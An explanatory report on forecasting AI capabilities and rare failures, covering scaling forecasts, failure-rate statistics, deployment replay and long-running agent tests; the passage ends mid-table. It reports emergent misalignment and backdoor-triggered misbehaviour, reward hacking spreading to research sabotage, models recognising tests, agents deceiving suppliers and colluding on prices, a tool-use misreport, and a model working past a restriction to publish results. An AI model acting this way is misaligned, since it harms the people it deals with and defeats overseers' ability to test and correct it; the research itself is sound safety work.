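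*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained on records of 144 training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts task scores for the rest. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve, even though the curve used the true future loss. It also correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the better score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the curve.

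The predictor did well on models with up to 12 billion parameters, even though it was trained on results from models with 1 billion or fewer. However, the tests covered only tasks in which a model chooses among fixed answers. On MMLU, its average error was 2 points, but always predicting the average score in the training records gave an error of only 3.9. A low average error could also hide a large error in predicting a single jump in performance.

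In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast a ceiling score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining should not exceed. They fitted the ceiling to models from one period and tested it on models released in the next, usually three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of 98%. They tested only amounts of computing found in both periods, so the results don't show whether the ceiling holds for larger models.

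| Method | What it forecasts | How far ahead it was tested |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | The point at which success begins | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computing |
| Hu and colleagues | Scores later in the same training run | Up to 5 times the computing |
| Zhang and colleagues | The best scores to expect for a given amount of computing | The next period, with no increase in computing |

Forecasts can reach much further once models have begun to succeed at a task. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecasts of task performance across a thousandfold increase in computing. Averages over many tasks are also easier to forecast than single tasks, which may be why the growth of time horizons has been fairly steady. But evaluators often worry most about abilities that no existing model has, and none of these methods can be used on a task that nobody has thought to test.

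People's forecasts also have a mixed record. CSET describes competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, in which participants bet real money on future benchmark scores. Their 2021 forecasts for the following year were far too low on some tasks, but their 2022 forecasts were much more accurate.

### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools, which can change its abilities without changing its size. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the ceiling on knowledge questions, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast based on pretraining alone is therefore most likely to underestimate how well a model will do mathematics and follow instructions.

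The estimated best score on a set of hard mathematics problems also kept rising for models of the same size. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% at the start of the researchers' data to 94% at the end. On a harder version of MMLU, the estimated best score for models of this size rose from 15% to 52%. Better training after pretraining probably explains much of the rise in mathematics, but newer models of the same size may also have been trained on more text. Some may have been trained on the test questions. The researchers looked for signs of this on a different mathematics test and found no clear evidence, though they could not rule out a modest effect.

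The effect of later training can depend on a model's size. Wei and colleagues report that an early method of training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different design. A developer who had tested the method only on small models would have dropped it, but it would also have been wrong to conclude that the benefit required 100 billion parameters.

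Better prompting can improve a model's performance without any further training. CSET notes that some older models became much better at mathematics when asked to work step by step. An evaluation done before such a technique is discovered understates what users can later get from the same model.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Later training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning here that they expressed harmful aims or gave malicious advice. Some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave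 no misaligned answers to these questions.

The eight questions were chosen because they brought out the effect, so the 20% rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. "Emergent" also has a different meaning here, since the behaviour came from narrow training and not from an increase in model size.

A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, the model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become broadly misaligned. In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise.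 An evaluator who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the misalignment.

Before publishing, the team showed AI safety researchers a list of possible experimental outcomes that included the real ones. The researchers rated the real outcomes as highly surprising.

Later work found emergent misalignment in much smaller models and with other kinds of training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A developer can therefore screen a training dataset on a small, cheap model first, although a clean result wouldn't prove that the data is safe for a larger one.

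Researchers at OpenAI offered a partial explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a toxic character and becomes stronger after such training. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less misaligned. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a kind of character it had already learned from pretraining text. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

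That repair may not work everywhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to sabotage research code and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent, so evaluators who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

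Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. The model still cheated on the tasks, but it learned to associate cheating less strongly with other bad behaviour.

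## Why do rare failures appear only after release?

A failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests. If people use the model ten million times a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day. A developer can therefore test a model carefully, find nothing wrong, and get the first complaints within hours of release, even though the model hasn't changed.

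A failure can be rare because few people send the input that causes it, or because the model seldom gives the bad answer to a common input. Test reports don't always separate the two. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 difficult prompts and reported a harmful result for four of the prompts. The report doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

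### How many clean tests are enough?

If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

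After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which would allow up to 30,000 failures a day in a system used ten million times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, which isn't an estimate. Drug regulators apply the same rule of three to side effects that people report only after a medicine goes on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this use of the rule can make those side effects look more common than they are.

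Three million answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $60,000 at the output price of Claude Fable 5.2. Three million agent runs like the one in the earlier cost example would cost over $11 million. The answers also need checking. If the true failure rate is one in a million and an automated judge wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, the judge will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

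The table shows how likely a test is to miss a failure completely.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

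The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, and AdvBench, a widely used one, has 520. Suites of this size are large enough to measure common failures. Passing all 520 tests is almost 14 times as likely if a model's failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.03 times as likely if the rate is one in 20,000 as it is if the rate is one in 10,000, so it hardly helps to tell those two rates apart.

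All of these figures assume independent tests. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth only about 274 independent ones.

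### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring the input's elicitation probability, its chance of producing a given failure. If one input fails once in a thousand answers and another once in a billion, a single answer to each would probably look fine, but their elicitation probabilities differ by a factor of a million.

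Suppose a shop's chatbot should always reply in English but occasionally replies in French. An evaluator collects 999 real customer messages and estimates the elicitation probability p of each. The evaluator can do this by sampling many answers to each message and counting the French ones. If the failure is one exact sentence, the evaluator can instead calculate p from the model's probability for each token in that sentence, which takes very little computing even when p is one in a million.

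The evaluator then converts each p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of all messages that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S = aψ + b

This is a straight line, and the evaluator fits a and b to the ten highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) infer from one of the original graphs that the i-th highest of m scores gets a share of i/(m + 1). With 999 messages, the highest score has a share of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest 1 in 100.

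To forecast the highest score among n messages, the evaluator sets S to 1/n and solves for ψ, then converts the score back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

If the fitted values are a = −5.68 and b = −19.52, the results are as follows.

| Messages | Score of the worst message | Its chance of a French reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
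| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

The first two rows are within the range of the test, and the other two are forecasts. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 999 messages would almost certainly have seen no French. The worst of 100,000 messages is forecast to get a French reply about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer fails when the model answers every message once. This chance can be high even if no message is especially risky. If each of 100,000 messages has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a reply in French, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%.

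### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic models from 2024, using machine-written requests for dangerous information. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest elicitation probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were usually small in absolute terms.

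Underestimates matter most, because they give a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any request would succeed in more than half of its attempts. None of the experiments extrapolated more than a thousandfold, but a popular product may require a forecast from thousands of tests to billions of uses.

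The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range and that the test contains the same kinds of input as real use. It relies on only ten scores, so a few unusual inputs can change the forecast considerably.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

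Another of their experiments shows how this can happen. A model had to keep a password secret, and the most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the messages. A test of 44 messages usually contained none of these attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the test described how the model handled ordinary attacks and was little help in predicting how it would handle the stronger ones.

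Schwarzer and Niekum responded by training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. This cut the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold in the password experiment and 3.2-fold on WildChat. A model trained this way might learn to get better scores without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, where it doesn't affect the score. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies. The original model had revealed the password in 388, and the trained model in none. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether the approach works on the strongest models.

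### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, an evaluator who samples 500 answers will probably not see it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They then correct for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

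weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the bad answers divided by the number of answers sampled. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are bad, and the original model is 1/2,000 as likely as the altered one to produce each of them. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Altering the model requires access to its internal parameters, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders.

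The same researchers showed that checking only one answer per request can miss harmful ones. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of the 10,000 was harmful for 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. With so many answers, some of the increase could come from the judge occasionally marking a harmless answer as harmful. Such mistakes probably don't explain most of Llama's increase, unless the judge makes many more of them on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

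Rewording a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that chance from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An evaluator who tests only one wording can therefore get a very misleading result, however precisely they measure the chance for that wording.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare failures occur without access to the model's parameters. The software tries a batch of inputs, keeps those with the worst results, searches for similar inputs that do at least as badly, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth three times, the remaining inputs represent one in 1,000 of the original range. If half of those cause the failure, the estimated rate is one in 2,000. The researchers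 used it to estimate how often models write extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

However, the inputs were strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical procedure, and changing the procedure changed the estimated rate. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't estimate how often a failure will occur in real use.

### What more samples cannot repair

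Even three million tests without a failure may reveal nothing about kinds of input that the tests don't include. Suppose 1% of real messages mix two languages, the test set contains none of these, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of them. At ten million messages a day, the model would fail on 100 mixed-language messages a day. A larger test set drawn from the same source would still miss these failures.

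Distribution shift of this kind seems common. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a common measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.06 to the real requests. The real requests were a sample of ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad tests of deliberate attacks.

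Use also changes after release. People try new things when a model becomes more capable, attackers adapt to its defences, and new tools, world events and the school year affect what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during this time, so changes in use were probably not the only cause.

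Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled nearly all of the conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. A model that can recognise tests when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. But GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning far more often in tests of whether it would deceive or cheat than in real use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators now have to work out how a model that recognises it is being watched would behave when it isn't.

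A large test can be much less informative if the model recognises when it is being tested. If a model completes three million tests without a failure, but recognises 99% of them and behaves better in those, only the other 30,000 are informative about its behaviour in real use. The rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate then rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

### Replaying real conversations

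Developers can reduce both problems by building tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and an automated judge checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same judge to its real conversations to check their forecasts. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

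In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replay correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common for 84% of the kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult messages that had caused trouble before, could be compared with replay only on disallowed content, such as sexual material. There, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

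For GPT-5.4, however, the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed. Replay gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates did change substantially.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, though they ran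 this check only after the release.

Replayed conversations also look like real ones to a model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Replay is harder for agents, because their tools depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses in coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model was given the original run, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

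A company can also simulate the users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations, and running 100 of them takes under ten minutes. These tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting before the problems reached customers. The tools that change records return invented responses in these tests, so the tests can't show whether the bank's real systems would respond correctly or quickly enough.

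Outside evaluators usually can't replay recent conversations, because OpenAI and other developers keep them private. Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but not enough to decide which model to release.

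Replay covers only a single reply, so it misses failures that develop during long runs. The ChatGPT data also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the imbalance afterwards, but this wouldn't help with a failure that depends on a tool no previous model had.

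Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in current traffic and estimate how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. Because the sample would come from current traffic, it would change as the users change. A developer that first releases the model to a small share of users may have time to act on the forecast before everyone else gets access.

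## What appears only when agents run for days or work together?

An agent that works for days may take thousands of steps. In the simplest model of such a run, the steps are independent and any mistake makes the run fail, so a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting one step right.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
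| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Under this model, an agent with a tenth of the error rate can work about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The improvement can be easy to miss in a short test. Increasing the success rate per step from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point to the success rate on ten-step tasks, but raises it from 37% to 90% on 1,000-step tasks.

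### Why real runs depart from the simple model

Agents can recover from some mistakes. For example, a programming agent that runs its own tests will notice and fix many of its errors. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an error unfixed, and it finishes 100 steps successfully about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it fixed none.

Some mistakes make further mistakes more likely. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, but one that real runs often don't match. In one study they cite, coding agents showed measurable signs of strain before they failed. In another, failures clustered at one stage of the work, after the agent had already found the right code. Neither pattern would appear if errors were independent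 and equally likely at every step. Chen and colleagues conclude that long runs tend either to go fine or to derail completely, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

This makes it risky to extrapolate from short tests. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of ten-step tasks. If its errors are independent, it will succeed on 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of 100-step tasks. If it fails only by misreading the instructions at the start, it will succeed on 90% of them. If it becomes more error-prone as a run goes on, the figure could be far below 35%. The ten-step score is the same in all three cases, so the evaluator has to run the long tasks to find out which one applies. A time horizon isn't enough to determine this either, because it describes success across tasks of different lengths, not what happens within a run.

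### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the agent-testing company Andon Labs, tested whether AI agents could keep a simple business going. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It must find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another model writes the suppliers' replies and estimates how customers will react to each product's price. None of these jobs is hard, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens.

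Each model ran five times, and the score was its net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218, but its lowest result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. One person, who tried the task once for five hours, finished with $844.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. It couldn't stock the machine, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. Every model had runs that derailed, and those runs rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, so lack of memory is probably not the main cause.

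Five runs are too few to measure how often a model derails. Even if none of the five derails, the 95% upper bound on the derailment rate is 45%.

Those models are now old, and newer ones can run the business for much longer. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run the machine for a simulated year, and their score is the money in the bank at the end. They also face dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to an outside description, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515.

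The change from net worth to bank balance can alter which run scores highest. In the original study, only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash. It wasn't the run with the highest net worth, in which the model had kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storeroom.

An agent can get good results and still behave badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Earlier models behaved similarly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending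 Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 made up competing bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

The scoring rewards this behaviour, because an agent that owes a customer $3 and doesn't pay finishes with $3 more. The final balance doesn't show whether the money came from sensible pricing or unpaid bills. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark that also has agents run vending businesses, notes more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. To find out whether an agent was honest, an evaluator has to read its emails or have an automated judge read them.

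The simulation is also weak evidence of how a model would treat real suppliers and customers. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and recalled details of the paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It treated complaints and supplier bankruptcies as possible traps, placed only small orders, and came twelfth.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which uses real money, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. This shows that a short test of profit can favour an agent that does very little. It doesn't show that the simulated results are wrong, because few new businesses would make a profit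 in 77 hours.

### How researchers measure drift

An agent can also drift from its instructions, often starting with a minor breach. For example, a programming agent allowed to edit only certain files might first make a small change to a neighbouring file and end up editing directories that its user had put off limits.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but did not instruct it to switch. The profitable companies and the low-emission companies were separate groups, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

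The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without this pressure:

drift = share of the budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline − share under pressure

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the drift is 0.2. In some experiments, the agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily before returning to its main one. In those experiments, the researchers also measured drift through inaction, when an agent failed to sell stocks left over from the temporary goal.

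All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree. Average drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the models when the instructions simply told the agent to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. The most reliable agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

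Small drift scores on this measure mean little. The researchers counted a run as zero if the agent followed its goal more closely than in the baseline, and then averaged 20 runs. If chance alone moved half the runs up by 0.1 and half down by 0.1, the average would be 0.05, even though the agent hadn't drifted. Scores above 0.5 are much too large to explain this way. But they may partly reflect a reasonable response to vague instructions, since a fund manager might well adjust when stakeholders keep asking for something else.

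Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and more explicit instructions. They measured drift at each step, so an agent that returned to its goal could get back to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

If 60% of the budget is in the right stocks and 40% is in the wrong ones, drift is 0.4. Under the original kind of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

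The result changed when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. When they took over after 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, usually identified the right goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the experiment. In the longest version, other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks that GPT-4o-mini had left them.

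Handovers like this could happen in ordinary use, for instance when a company upgrades its model halfway through a project. A test that starts from an empty history would miss the problem. Evaluators can test for it fairly cheaply by reusing one drifted history and running only the steps after the handover. But Menon and colleagues reused a history from a single GPT-4o-mini run, and other histories might produce more or less drift.

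How often a model followed the system's instructions when a user's message directly contradicted them didn't predict how well it would resist drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system more often than several models that had resisted inherited drift better. An evaluator therefore can't replace the long test with a quick check of whose instructions the model obeys.

Drift isn't always harmful. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents in an emergency room to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifted was moving towards what most doctors would consider right. The score measures distance from the instructions, so an evaluator has to judge separately whether the instructions are right.

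### Does drift keep growing?

If drift kept growing, any agent would eventually abandon its instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off in conversations of about eight to ten turns. They measured how much a model's probabilities for the next token differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as an example of a model that keeps to the goal. They then related the change from one turn to the next to the current distance D:

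change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, the distance settles around −a/b, which is 20 when a = 6 and b = −0.3. With those values, a model at a distance of 10 would move about 3 further away on the next turn, and a model at 30 would move about 3 closer.

The researchers also reminded the models of the user's goal twice during the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6. An automated judge also scored the models' replies 0.2 to 0.6 points higher after reminders, on a five-point scale.

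Reminders are easy to add, and this is reasonable evidence that they help. The evidence that drift levels off is weaker. An unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one through chance alone, which would make b negative even if nothing pulled the model back. The distance also includes ordinary differences in style between the models and GPT-4.1, so not all of it is drift. Ten turns with small models and simulated users provide little evidence about how an agent behaves when it works for a week.

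These studies tested real models with simulated markets, patients and users. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated the agents too. It projects a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% across 847 workflows, based on a simulation of how agents might behave. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and shouldn't be cited as measurements of drift in real systems.

An agent can also lose instructions when its scaffold summarises the earlier part of a long run. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that such summaries can drop safety rules, because a rule that hasn't come up for several hours looks irrelevant to the task. A scaffold can prevent this loss by keeping the original instructions outside the part it summarises, though this doesn't ensure that the model follows them.

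### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. When OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff monitored access, the model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

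Much of the trouble came from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, a user told it to share a result only inside the company, but it instead followed the instructions to publish that came with the public test it was working on. It took about an hour to get past the restriction, so a test that ended after half an hour would have recorded no failure.

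In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together the steps led to something OpenAI would not have approved. A safeguard that checks actions one by one can miss this.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, so it trained the new model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has checked what the model is doing. When the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious breach of the safeguards in the following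 weeks.

The report gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how common the failures were or how much the changes reduced them. The replays also tested the safeguards on situations that OpenAI already knew about. Tests built from incidents are good at preventing repeats, but somebody has to notice the first incident. Limited, monitored access helped OpenAI notice these problems before they spread to more users.

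### When agents deal with one another

Some misbehaviour can appear only when agents interact. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Testing the agent alone could not have revealed this, because it would have had no competitors to agree a price with.

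The tendency to fix prices also varies between models and between simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices in the arena, and that it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In September 2026, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in four games, but they played only against one another, so any of them might behave differently with a competitor that proposes a deal.

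Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, studied larger groups over a longer time. They put ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, kept diaries and records of their relationships, and could propose and vote on laws. An agent died if it ran out of energy, and the agents could also vote to remove one another. The rules prohibited violence, theft, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings.

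The researchers ran five versions of the town for 15 days each. In each of the first four, a different model controlled all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The table combines the paper's results with crime counts from *Emergence World*, a web page by Emergence AI, which built the simulation.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
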